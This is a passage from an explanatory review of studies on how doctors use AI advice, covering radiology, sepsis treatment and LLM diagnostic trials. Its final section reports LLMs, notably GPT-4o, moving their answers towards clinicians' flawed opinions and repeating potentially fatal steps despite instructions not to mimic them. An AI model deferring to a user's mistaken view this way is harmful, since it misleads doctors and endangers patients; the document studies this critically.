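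With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition, and the researchers can give each part its own weight:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(her own odds).

If *b* and *d* are both 1 and she judges the AI's evidence correctly, she follows Bayes' rule. If *b* is smaller than *d*, she gives the AI too little weight compared with her own opinion, which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*. They estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.87. If we treat *d* as 1 for simplicity, the radiologist in the example would move from 20 percent to 26 percent instead of 50.

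But automation neglect cannot explain why the AI did harm, because on its own it would only make the AI less helpful. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight still adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but not far enough. If the AI changes her decision, it changes it to the one that Bayes' rule recommends. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for the case where *d* is 1.

The harm comes from another mistake, which they call *signal dependence neglect*. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so their opinions rest partly on the same evidence, but she treats the AI's prediction as if it were entirely new.

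Suppose 10 percent of patients have an opacity, a radiologist sees a shadow and thinks there is a 60 percent chance of one, and the AI gives 35 percent. Because 35 is higher than the usual 10 percent, it looks like evidence of an opacity, so she raises her estimate. But the AI is probably responding to the same shadow she has already taken into account, and gives it less weight than she did. Suppose only 45 percent of patients with this pair of estimates have an opacity. She should then have lowered her estimate from 60 to 45 percent, but with the estimated *b* of 0.26, and again treating *d* as 1, she raises it to 69.

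The real radiologists behaved much like this. When the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 percent, they raised their own estimates on average, although under Bayes' rule they should have lowered them.

### How well the model fits

To estimate the model, Agarwal and colleagues used the radiologists who had read the same X-ray with and without the AI, and treated the unaided answer as the radiologist's own opinion. They calculated the correct strength of the AI's evidence by training a separate algorithm to predict the reference standard from both opinions. Because a radiologist's answer varies from one reading to the next, they corrected for this noise using other radiologists' opinions of the same X-ray. The model fitted far better when it assumed that radiologists ignore the overlap than when it assumed that they allow for it.

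They also sorted the readings by how a radiologist who neglects signal dependence would update. In some, she would move in the right direction without overshooting, and in others she would move in the wrong direction. In the rest, she would move in the right direction but might overshoot, so the theory makes no clear prediction.

| What the theory predicts | Share of readings | Observed change in error, in points |
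|---|---|---|
| AI helps | 24.7% | 11.1 lower |
| Unclear, may overshoot | 53.8% | 3.3 higher |
| AI harms | 21.5% | 4.3 higher |

Multiplying each change by its share gives a gain of 2.7 points from the first row and a combined loss of 2.7 points from the other two. The average effect was close to zero because these gains and losses almost exactly cancelled.

The real gains and losses were probably smaller than the table suggests. The researchers sorted the readings partly by the radiologist's unaided answer, so answers that were far off by chance are likely to be in the first row, and those would have improved on a second reading anyway. The fitted model predicts an improvement of only 3.0 points in that row.

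The researchers preregistered the experiment, but not the model or the tests between its versions. They take no position on whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood what the AI could do. A radiologist who reasons perfectly but believes that the AI uses different information from hers would make the same errors as one who reasons badly. The model describes only how the answers change. The think-aloud recordings were meant to show what people were thinking.

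### Dividing the cases

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's opinion with their own, a hospital might do better to keep the two apart. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if the AI read every X-ray first and its prediction determined whether the decision went to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who could see the prediction. The best division of cases minimises the cost of mistakes plus the cost of the radiologist's time, which they put at $10 per patient.

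The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on how much a missed finding costs. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists should take over more of the cases where the AI is uncertain, up to about half of all cases. They should decide most of these without seeing the AI's prediction. The division with the fewest costly errors would also save about $5 per patient in radiologists' time, compared with having an unassisted radiologist read every case.

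If radiologists followed Bayes' rule, cases would need to be divided differently. Once a miss cost more than $100, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI's prediction, because she would use it well. Whether to show the prediction therefore depends on how radiologists use it, and can't be decided from the average effect alone.

The calculation is much simpler than hospital practice. It considers one finding at a time, whereas a real chest X-ray may show several. If the AI decides whether there is an opacity but a radiologist still has to check for broken ribs, the hospital saves little time. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases the AI was unsure about. The radiologists in the experiment had seen just 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand. With training or longer experience, they might learn to combine its opinion with their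 own better.

### A clot detector in hospital practice

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows radiologists who used the same AI for years on real patients. The AI looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. More than 30 percent of patients die without treatment, compared with fewer than 10 percent with it. To look for a clot, doctors inject a dye that makes blood vessels appear white on a CT scan, and a radiologist searches hundreds of images for dark gaps.

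When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious image. Otherwise it shows a grey marker and leaves the scan where it was. The researchers collected 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists at eight sites of one hospital system between 2012 and 2024. The sites began using the software between 2019 and 2022.

Radiologists agreed with the software 84 percent of the time when it flagged a clot and 97 percent of the time when it did not. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept its negative results more readily than its flags, but the two figures are hard to compare because radiologists diagnose a clot in only about 10 percent of scans. Someone who diagnosed clots in a random 10 percent of scans would agree with 90 percent of the negative results and only 10 percent of the flags. Much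 of the agreement would also have occurred without the software, because radiologists and the software can both detect a large clot. The alerts nearly always appeared after the radiologist had opened the scan.

Radiologists rejected 30 percent of the software's flags in the first year but only 12 percent by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. The hospital may also have encouraged them to accept flags to avoid liability for missed clots. Any of these would produce the same decline. The software's display also improved over the years, and the group of radiologists changed.

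### Radiologists who rejected half the flags

Some radiologists rejected far more flags than others. Even in the fifth year, the radiologist at the 95th percentile rejected about 50 percent, while the median radiologist rejected none.

Chance could produce much of this difference, because the typical radiologist saw few flags. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, and the software flagged about 11 percent of them, or about seven a year. If every radiologist had the same 16 percent chance of rejecting any flag, about 30 percent of those who saw seven flags would reject none, and about 9 percent would reject at least three, or 43 percent or more of their flags. The radiologists probably do differ, but yearly rates based on so few flags exaggerate how much. The analysis of the 140 chest X-ray readers corrected for chance variation, but these are raw rates.

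The records also offer a hint about how radiologists reached their decisions, because the system logged whether a radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's alert before signing her report. Those who did so least, for about 8 percent of alerts, and those who did so most, for about 45 percent, both agreed with 81 percent of the flags. A group in between, at 26 percent, agreed with 91 percent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the lowest and highest groups arrived at the same rate differently, the lowest by bypassing the software and the highest by examining its evidence and finding reasons to reject it. But cursor movement is a poor measure of attention, because a radiologist can see an alert without pointing at it.

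### Who was right to reject?

A radiologist who rejects half of the flags may be catching the software's mistakes or missing dangerous clots. The hospital records cannot show which, because they contain the software's and the radiologist's answers but no independent answer to check them against.

Later scans can't reliably show whether the radiologist or the software was right. Only 3.8 percent of patients had another scan within 30 days, and their doctors presumably ordered it because something worried them. The published percentages imply that only about 26 of these patients had a radiologist who had rejected a flag. In about 31 percent of those cases, the radiologist and the software both found a clot on the second scan. The radiologist may have missed it at first, or it may have formed since. In another 65 percent, both found nothing, which could mean that the rejection was right or that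 a real clot had dissolved.

Comparing the patients' health instead could also mislead, because the radiologists read scans from different patients. One may work at a site with blurrier scans, where the software raises more false alarms and rejecting half of its flags is right. Another may work nights in the emergency department and see sicker patients, more of whom will die whatever she reports. If the hospital assigned scans to radiologists at random, those who reject many flags and those who reject few would have similar patients. A difference in deaths or missed clots would then be evidence about which group read better, though it would not show who was right about any single scan.

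Comparing the years before and after the software arrived has the same weakness. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but in their table the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3 to 5.1 percent, a larger increase than chance would easily produce. One-year mortality barely changed. The 30-day rise is not evidence that the software caused deaths, because the share of scans from emergency departments also rose, from 56 to 75 percent, and the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic. For the same reason, stable mortality would not have shown that the software was safe. The researchers plan to estimate the software's causal effects using the sites' different adoption dates and the partly random assignment of patients to radiologists.

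### Experts disagree without AI too

Even a fair comparison of radiologists who use AI would not show that the AI caused their differences. Before they had the software, at least a quarter of the radiologists in the hospital study diagnosed no clots, while another quarter diagnosed them in more than 12 percent of their scans. Afterwards, the middle half of the radiologists diagnosed clots in 7 to 13 percent of their scans. The software may have made their rates more similar, but they were also reading more scans each, and rates based on more scans vary less by chance.

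Other professions have the same problem. Lim, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance*, point out that doctors choose different first treatments for similar patients and that judges differ in how readily they grant bail. Records show only one person's decision on each case, so nobody can directly see what a colleague would have done. In the study's medical data, more than 400 doctors averaged fewer than nine patients each.

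The method predicts the typical decision for each case from its recorded features, then identifies which doctors regularly depart from it and on what kinds of cases. Shuffling the doctors' names and rerunning the analysis helps show whether a pattern could be chance. The method doesn't need a separate model for each doctor, but it assumes that nothing missing from the records affects both who gets a case and what they decide. If difficult patients go to a particular specialist for unrecorded reasons, she will seem to have unusual preferences even if her decisions differ only because of her patients.

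The chest X-ray experiment avoided this by assigning patients at random and having every radiologist work both with and without the AI. Without the AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. Using it changed each radiologist's average error by less than 1.5 points. Most of the difference between two radiologists using the AI therefore existed before either saw its predictions.

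## Intensive care doctors who adapted the advice on sepsis

A radiologist can only accept or reject a clot detector's flag, but a doctor choosing a treatment can follow part of the advice, change the dose or wait. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested how this flexibility affects the quality of decisions. They asked 228 critical care physicians in the United States to choose treatments in written cases, mostly with AI advice, which was often poor. They conclude that doctors who saw a single recommendation improved on poor advice by choosing a plan close to it. The doctors' choices did shift in this way, but there is much less evidence that they could tell good advice from bad, or that the advice made their decisions better than unaided ones.

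### Fluids, vasopressors and a grid of plans

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often drops so far that the organs get too little blood. Doctors can raise it with intravenous fluids or vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Later, doctors may give diuretics to make the body pass the extra fluid. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* explains that guidelines don't settle how much fluid a particular patient needs or whether to start vasopressors early.

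The researchers arranged 12 treatment plans on a grid that combined four fluid choices (diuretics, no fluid, up to a litre, or more than a litre) with three vasopressor choices (none, one or several). They added two to four conditional plans for each patient, such as giving less than a litre of fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the fluid didn't work. Doctors picked one plan for the next four hours.

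The AI found the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records, grouped them by the treatment given, and recommended the treatment with the lowest rate of death in hospital. This can mislead because doctors tend to withdraw treatment from patients who are already recovering, which makes doing little look safer than it is.

In a test on the records of 6,928 other patients, the AI's recommendations scored better overall than what the original doctors had done, but lost this advantage in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and in patients whose plausible treatments differed widely. The researchers chose complex patients for the experiment because guidelines already cover the simple ones. One was Margaret, a previously healthy 63-year-old with a kidney infection. Her blood pressure was still 71/53 after a litre of fluid, but faint crackles in her lungs suggested more fluid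 might be risky.

The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to one of three advice formats. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and the third saw one to three options to avoid. Each doctor decided four to six cases, including one, chosen at random, that came without advice.

### How often doctors chose the best plan

Five critical care specialists with 15 to 22 years of experience set the reference standard. Without seeing the AI's output, they scored every plan for every patient from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). The researchers called a plan optimal if no other plan for that patient scored higher.

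| Advice shown | Optimal plans chosen | Optimal plans if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from unaided decisions. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons). It led to significantly better decisions than showing the options to avoid (p = 0.002), but that doesn't show that either format is better than no advice.

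Sivaraman and colleagues emphasise that doctors given a single recommendation did far better than if they had always followed it, 56.3 against 31.8 percent. But doctors who ignored the recommendation would have been expected to reach 47.1 percent, so most of that gap is not evidence of how they used it. Only the remaining 9 points could be a benefit of the advice, and they could be due to chance.

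The researchers' preregistered analysis, which used the full 7-point scores instead of counting optimal plans, gives even less support for a benefit. There, the odds of a higher-scoring decision were 1.22 times as high with the recommendation as without advice (95% interval 0.89 to 1.67). When the researchers counted optimal plans, the ratio was 1.69. They say they switched because the new measure is easier to interpret, which is true, but the new measure also makes the recommendation look more useful.

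One supplementary analysis did find a significant advantage over unaided decisions. It used a looser definition of a good plan and adjusted for the quality of the advice. Because it was one of several analyses of the same data, the result justifies repeating the experiment but does not prove a benefit.

### Plans next to the recommended one

The researchers compared each doctor's choice with the AI's on the grid to find out how doctors used the advice. Suppose the AI recommends up to a litre of fluid and one vasopressor. A doctor who picks exactly that has chosen a *mentioned* plan. If she chooses the same amount of fluid but no vasopressor, her plan is *adjacent*, because it matches the recommendation on one axis of the grid and is one step away on the other. If she gives diuretics and no vasopressor, her plan is *other*.

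| Choice | Unaided | With one recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned plan, all cases | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| Adjacent plan, all cases | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| Adjacent plan, good advice | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Adjacent plan, poor advice | 25.5% | 38.8% |

Overall, doctors chose adjacent plans as often with the recommendation as without it. But they chose these plans much less often when the advice was good (p = 0.003) and seem to have chosen them more often when it was poor. The increase alone could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes is very unlikely to be (p < 0.001).

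The two shifts cancelled because the smaller one occurred in the cases with poor advice, which were more numerous. The published percentages imply that the advice was good in about two of the six cases. A fall of 27.4 points in a third of the cases lowers the overall share by about 9 points, and a rise of 13.3 points in the other two-thirds raises it about as much. The dose changes in the radiotherapy study would have cancelled similarly in a pooled average.

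A count of how often doctors followed the advice would not show this. By that count, 27 percent followed the recommendation and 73 percent did not, but the 73 percent would include both doctors who ignored the recommendation and doctors who took its fluid plan and changed the vasopressor. The count would also overstate the AI's influence, since 8 percent of doctors who had not seen the recommendation chose the same plan.

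When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were usually better than other plans. Their odds of being optimal were about 48 times as high, although this estimate is very imprecise (95% interval 14 to 173). A doctor who moved from a distant plan to an adjacent one was therefore likely to improve her decision.

But whether adapting the advice helped depended on the kind of mistakes the AI made. In these cases, its recommendation was often only one step from a plan the experts preferred, so a doctor could gain by following it partway. If the AI had recommended diuretics for a patient who badly needed fluid, a doctor who partly followed the advice might have done worse than one who ignored it.

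### Could doctors tell good advice from poor?

Sivaraman and colleagues say that doctors chose adjacent plans selectively, depending on the quality of the advice, but a much simpler habit could produce the same pattern.

The share of plans adjacent to the AI's recommendation could fall with good advice and rise with poor advice even if no doctor recognised that the advice was poor. This could happen if some doctors just moved one step towards whatever the AI recommended. In the cases with good advice, nearly half of the unaided choices were already adjacent, so many of these doctors would move from an adjacent plan to the recommended one. In the cases with poor advice, only a quarter of the unaided choices were adjacent and most were further away, so more doctors would move into the adjacent plans than out of them.

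How often the doctors chose the AI's exact plan fits this explanation. They chose it more often when they saw it, but the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. If they had been good at recognising poor advice, the increase should have been smaller for that advice.

As in the mammogram click study, the quality of the advice was tied to the patient, so the comparison is between about two patients and four others. The two may have differed in other ways that made doctors more willing to accept a recommendation in full.

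The other two formats produced no such contrast. Doctors who saw options to consider chose one of them in 38.5 percent of cases, compared with 15.6 percent for unaided doctors. When those options were poor, the share still rose from 1.8 to 17.8 percent. Listing options to avoid had little effect, mostly because few doctors would have picked those plans anyway. But when the AI wrongly warned against a good plan, the share of doctors who chose it fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent.

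### What adapting looks like

The experiment recorded only the doctors' choices and their answers to follow-up questions. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, many of the same researchers had 25 fellows (doctors in specialist training) think aloud about four of the same patients, using the same AI model. Each fellow decided three cases with different AI displays and one without AI.

One of these patients, Deborah, had pneumonia and was already on one vasopressor. When the AI recommended a second, several fellows agreed that she might need it eventually but wanted to wait. One fellow planned to give fluids first and add the drug only if her blood pressure did not respond. The researchers call this *adaptation*, and they saw it most often when the AI recommended more aggressive treatment than the doctor would normally give.

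Intensive care doctors also think this way without AI. They often give a small amount of fluid partly to see how the patient responds, and one clinician explained that "response to treatment is diagnostic information." If a doctor starts two treatments at once, she can't tell which one worked. Postponing one may therefore reflect good practice rather than distrust of the AI.

The AI could also influence a doctor who rejected its plan. One fellow was surprised that, according to the AI, patients like Deborah did best without fluids or vasopressors, but then realised that the sedative she was probably receiving could be lowering her blood pressure. The fellow still decided to give some fluid, but to stop treatment if she improved. Another fellow disagreed with similar advice for Heather, who had liver disease. Explaining why she needed a vasopressor led this fellow to suspect that her liver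 disease had caused kidney failure, which strengthened the case for the drug. This fellow learned something about the patient by disagreeing, unlike the doctors in the lung scan study who explained away a suggestion by looking for faults in the AI.

Sometimes the AI led doctors to consider a treatment just by mentioning it. Every AI display for Richard, a patient with heart failure who had received a lot of fluid, mentioned diuretics. Of the 19 fellows who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those gave them. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them. These numbers are small, and the study did not measure whether any of the AI's influences on doctors led to better decisions.

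### Negotiating over dose and timing

The idea of adaptation goes back to the 2023 sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, which used an older model that learned a treatment policy from past patients' outcomes. The study asked 24 clinicians to think aloud as they made decisions. Twelve negotiated with the model's advice, following some parts and changing or postponing others. Seven ignored it throughout, three accepted or overrode each recommendation as a whole, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. Even the 12 who negotiated made half of their decisions without apparent influence from the AI.

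The clinicians had practical reasons to change the advice. The model sometimes recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one compared to "sprinkling water on her." Another was happy to let the AI set the exact amount once they agreed that the patient needed fluid. A third accepted a vasopressor in principle but would start with fluids and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluids did not work.

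The 2026 experiment added plans like this last one as a choice. For Margaret, the share of doctors who picked a conditional vasopressor was 24 percentage points higher among those who saw the single recommendation than among unaided doctors. The AI could not have recommended that plan, because it could only choose among the 12 unconditional ones.

Simple agreement rates in the 2023 study had shown little. Clinicians chose the same treatments as the AI in about 33 percent of decisions without its advice and 42 percent with it. Their agreement with the most common choice of unaided senior doctors fell from 63 to 50 percent. With the AI's advice, clinicians departed from that choice in 36 decisions, but only six of those fully matched the advice.

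That could mean the AI moved clinicians away from the usual treatment without persuading them to adopt its own. But for two of the four patients, the AI had recommended the same treatments as most of the senior doctors, so a clinician who departed from the usual treatment could not have matched the AI. The changes in agreement were also not statistically significant, so the clinicians' spoken reasoning is better evidence of negotiation than these numbers.

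### Did the advice make doctors think again?

Sivaraman and colleagues believe that a single recommendation worked best because it prompted doctors to reconsider the patient, while longer lists took up their attention. Few of the doctors' comments support this directly. Of the 158 doctors who left comments, seven wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case or re-evaluate it, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. Twelve doctors commented that the AI was useful for reconsidering a plan, and seven of them had seen the single recommendation.

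One doctor spent more time on the patient because it felt as though "someone else was watching over me judging my decision." The advice might have had the same effect on that doctor whatever it recommended.

After each case, the doctors also chose from a list of ways the AI might have influenced them. Those with a single recommendation were more likely than the others to report that it had made them second-guess their plan, and that it had given them an initial plan (p = 0.019 for both). The difference was not significant for reassessing the patient (p = 0.16), the option closest to what the researchers propose.

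A doctor can reach a plan adjacent to the AI's either by starting with her own idea and moving towards the AI's, or by starting with the AI's plan and moving away from it. She has reconsidered her own judgement only in the first case. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because each doctor chose a plan only once per case. Asking for a plan before showing the advice would have revealed which doctors moved towards the AI's plan, but it might also have made them as reluctant to change their answers as the veterinary radiologists were.

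The researchers added the comparison of mentioned, adjacent and other plans after collecting the data, to explain the main result. The shifts are therefore a good hypothesis to test in a new experiment, which could define good and poor advice beforehand and show doctors each kind for the same patients.

### A panel's opinion instead of a patient's survival

Nobody knows which plan would have given these patients the best chance of survival. The five specialists had to discuss 28 of the 88 plans because the scores they gave differed by more than three points. For some patients, even the highest-rated plan scored only 5 out of 7. Between them, unaided doctors chose an average of 7.7 different plans per patient, although 92 percent of the participants had at least five years of experience in intensive care. Some choices that counted as suboptimal may have been reasonable ones that this panel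 did not favour.

The panel and the AI also used different standards. The AI recommended the plan with the lowest death rate among similar patients, and the panel often disagreed with that choice. The panel's judgment is probably more reliable, because the AI's comparison can easily mislead. But if the AI was right about some of these patients, the doctors who changed its advice for them made the advice worse.

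The doctors typically spent less than two minutes on each case and could not examine the patient. In the 2023 study, 11 of the 24 clinicians said they would gather more information at the bedside. One would have settled a disagreement with the AI by raising the patient's legs and using ultrasound to see whether more fluid was likely to help.

Real treatment also continues after the first choice. A doctor who gives fluid and postpones the vasopressor may start the drug an hour later if the patient's blood pressure has not risen. Researchers would count her as rejecting part of the advice if they checked the record after 30 minutes, but as following it if they checked after four hours.

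## Doctors who consult a language model on written cases

In the studies described so far, the software or the researchers determined what AI output an expert could see. A doctor who consults a large language model (LLM), software such as ChatGPT that writes replies to what a user types, has more control because she decides whether to ask, what to ask and when to stop. Two doctors with the same patient and the same LLM may therefore read different advice. If they reach different decisions, the cause may be the advice, the doctors or both.

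### Fixed advice with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that avoided this problem by giving doctors ready-made recommendations. A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi randomly divided 44 physicians into two groups and gave them 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on LLMs that included how to evaluate their output critically. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Both groups could also use ordinary medical references.

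Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor was in graded the answers.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic reasoning** | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| **Leading diagnosis** | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

According to the trial listing on MedPath, a reasonable alternative to the correct leading diagnosis earned half marks, so the scores for leading diagnosis don't exactly match the share of correct diagnoses. The registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, but the results cover 44.

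These averages cover all six cases, but the advice differed in only three. If the planted errors had no effect on the other three cases, and the group with error-free advice did equally well on both halves, then the doctors with flawed advice scored about 62 percent on the altered cases on both measures. Before adjustment, that would be about 23 points below the other group on reasoning and 29 points below on the leading diagnosis.

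The standard deviation of the doctors' reasoning scores was 30.5 points with flawed advice and 19.7 without. Some of that increase comes from combining cases with good and bad advice, but on the same assumptions, the standard deviation within the three altered cases alone was about 35 points. Some answers must therefore have been far worse than others. Some doctors may have resisted the errors while others did not, or one planted error may have been much more convincing than the other two.

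About 70 percent of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. Similar rates make sense, because the doctors couldn't know a recommendation was wrong before reading it. As in the mammogram click study, some doctors may have avoided the errors because they never opened the advice.

Like the click study, the trial had no group without recommendations, so the 14 points may include answers that doctors would have gotten wrong on their own, as well as those they got wrong because of the recommendations.

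In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six. They told half the doctors how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmark tests and marked each recommendation with a traffic light based on ratings by three other LLMs. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Although the researchers call this a nudge, the traffic light also gave the doctors new evidence about which recommendations were wrong, so they could have improved by thinking harder about the cases or just by following the lights.

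### Access to a chatbot that did better alone

Most trials of chatbots let doctors write their own questions. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early one, in which 25 American physicians had GPT-4 as well as their usual references and another 25 had only the references. Each had an hour for up to six unpublished cases based on real patients. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent.

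The doctors may never have received the excellent advice they appear to have ignored. The researchers gave GPT-4 each complete case with a prompt they had refined, whereas the doctors typed whatever they liked.

Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, examined the chat logs to see whether this explained the gap. They first interviewed 22 physicians who had solved cases with GPT-4 and identified four approaches. *Copy-pasters* entered the entire case, *selective copy-pasters* entered parts of it, *summarizers* described it in their own words, and *searchers* asked short questions. One physician wrote summaries because "I don't want to feel like I'm outsourcing all of my thinking." Searchers often had a good idea of the answer and wanted only a specific fact. Nine of the 22 had tried more than one approach.

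Siden and colleagues classified how doctors consulted a language model in 95 diagnostic cases from Goh and colleagues' trial and 158 cases from a related trial of treatment decisions. They expected doctors who entered more of the case to score higher, but no approach was associated with higher scores. This is only weak evidence that the approach doesn't matter, because the doctors chose it themselves. A doctor who recognises a disease may look up one detail and score well, while a colleague who has no idea may paste in everything. Each case also got a single label, based on the largest amount of text the doctor had entered. A doctor who formed an opinion, looked up a fact and then pasted in the case would therefore get the same label as one who pasted it in before reading it.

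The logs also show that a doctor may use a chatbot on one case and not on another. All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived from the 2024 trial used GPT-4, but on four of the six cases, one or two of them did not consult it. In a chest pain trial, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, doctors also differed in what they entered. Many pasted in the case or the question, while others asked about guidelines or which treatments improve outcomes.

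Access to an LLM produced a far larger benefit in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial in Pakistan. The 58 physicians who finished it averaged 71.4 percent with an LLM and 42.6 percent without, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Access therefore closed about 70 percent of the gap between unaided doctors and the LLM alone, compared with about an eighth in the American trial, though the American figure is very uncertain.

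Both groups had training in AI, so the trial shows how access to the LLM affected trained doctors. It doesn't show what the training added, though the article presents the result as evidence that doctors need it. The doctors in Pakistan also scored much lower without the LLM than the Americans had, which left more room for improvement.

### A fixed procedure on the same American cases

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to get more out of GPT-4 by telling doctors how to consult it. They used the same cases and scoring scheme as Goh and colleagues, with 70 new physicians. Twenty-seven pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, then pasted in the case and their answers. GPT-4 had instructions to analyze the case itself and then compare its analysis with the doctor's, and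 the doctors could continue the conversation before submitting a final answer.

Doctors who saw the AI's analysis before answering averaged 85 percent. Those who answered first averaged 75 percent, then 82 percent after seeing the analysis. The difference between 85 and 82 percent could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 87 percent.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to tailoring the AI for collaboration. That may be part of the explanation, but their participants were also more used to chatbots. About 39 percent used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16 percent in the earlier trial. A facilitator also showed participants how to enter a case. No participants reconsidered their first answers without AI, so reconsidering may itself account for some of the rise from 75 to 82 percent.

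In the group that answered first, answers improved in 52 cases, got worse in 12 and stayed the same in 83, on a four-point score for the final diagnosis and next steps. (These add up to 147, although the analysis included 146.) The improvements were also larger, totalling 102 points against 13 for the losses. The average gain therefore hid much less harm than the zero average in the British mammography trial.

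Although the procedure was fixed, GPT-4 sometimes suggested different diagnoses to doctors who had entered the same case. Fourteen of the 43 doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis asked nothing after the required step, compared with three of the 27 who saw the analysis first. All 14 still changed at least one answer.

The AI's advice also seemed to depend on the doctor's opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases where the doctor had pasted them in, but in only 3 percent of cases where the AI answered first. Having the doctor answer first is meant to protect her judgement, but if she then gives the AI her answer, its advice may no longer be independent of her opinion.

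### When the doctor's opinion shapes the advice

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to LLMs with and without a clinician's opinion. They used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models, including different settings for how long a model reasons before answering. Each version analysed every case 20 times under each of three conditions.

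In the first condition, the model received only the case. In the second, it also received a list of possible diagnoses and next steps taken from the experts' published discussion. In the third, the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced clinician might propose. They always instructed the model to make its own analysis and, when it had a clinician's opinion, not to mimic it.

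The models' answers still moved towards the expert clinician's. When a model saw the expert's opinion, the share of runs in which it named at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8 to 93.5 percent. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3 to 53.8 percent. The correct diagnosis appeared on the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often on average, but the expert's list always contained it, so the model could have copied it.

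Flawed input lowered that share by 5.4 points on average, but GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed at its high reasoning setting. Of the proposed steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78 percent at least once in 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at the same setting repeated 11 percent.

A medical student prepared these opinions and a clinician checked them, so they may be tidier than what a busy doctor would type. Lopez and colleagues therefore also used 92 real answers that 28 clinicians had given to the six cases from Everett and colleagues' trial. They tested these only on GPT-4o. In 25 of the answers, the clinician had missed the correct diagnosis and left out steps needed to reach it.

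| Case | Flawed answers | Correct diagnosis listed, case only | Correct diagnosis listed, with the flawed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| **2** | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| **4** | 4 | 100% | 77.5% |
| **5** | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| **6** | 9 | 90% | 2.2% |

Across all these runs, the share that listed the correct diagnosis fell from 96 to 61 percent, but about 90 percent of the lost diagnoses came from case 6. There were no flawed answers to case 3. Three of the other five cases showed no effect and one was a near-total failure, so a hospital that knew only the average would wrongly expect a moderate risk with every patient.

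Five other clinicians had given better answers to case 6. When the researchers gave GPT-4o those answers, it listed the correct diagnosis in 98 percent of runs. So its reply would almost always have included the diagnosis for a doctor who already had it, and almost never for a doctor who had missed it, although both had entered the same patient into the same model. This shows how a chatbot can be least useful to the doctors who most need help, though it is only one case with an older model, and the researchers did not show the new replies to the clinicians.

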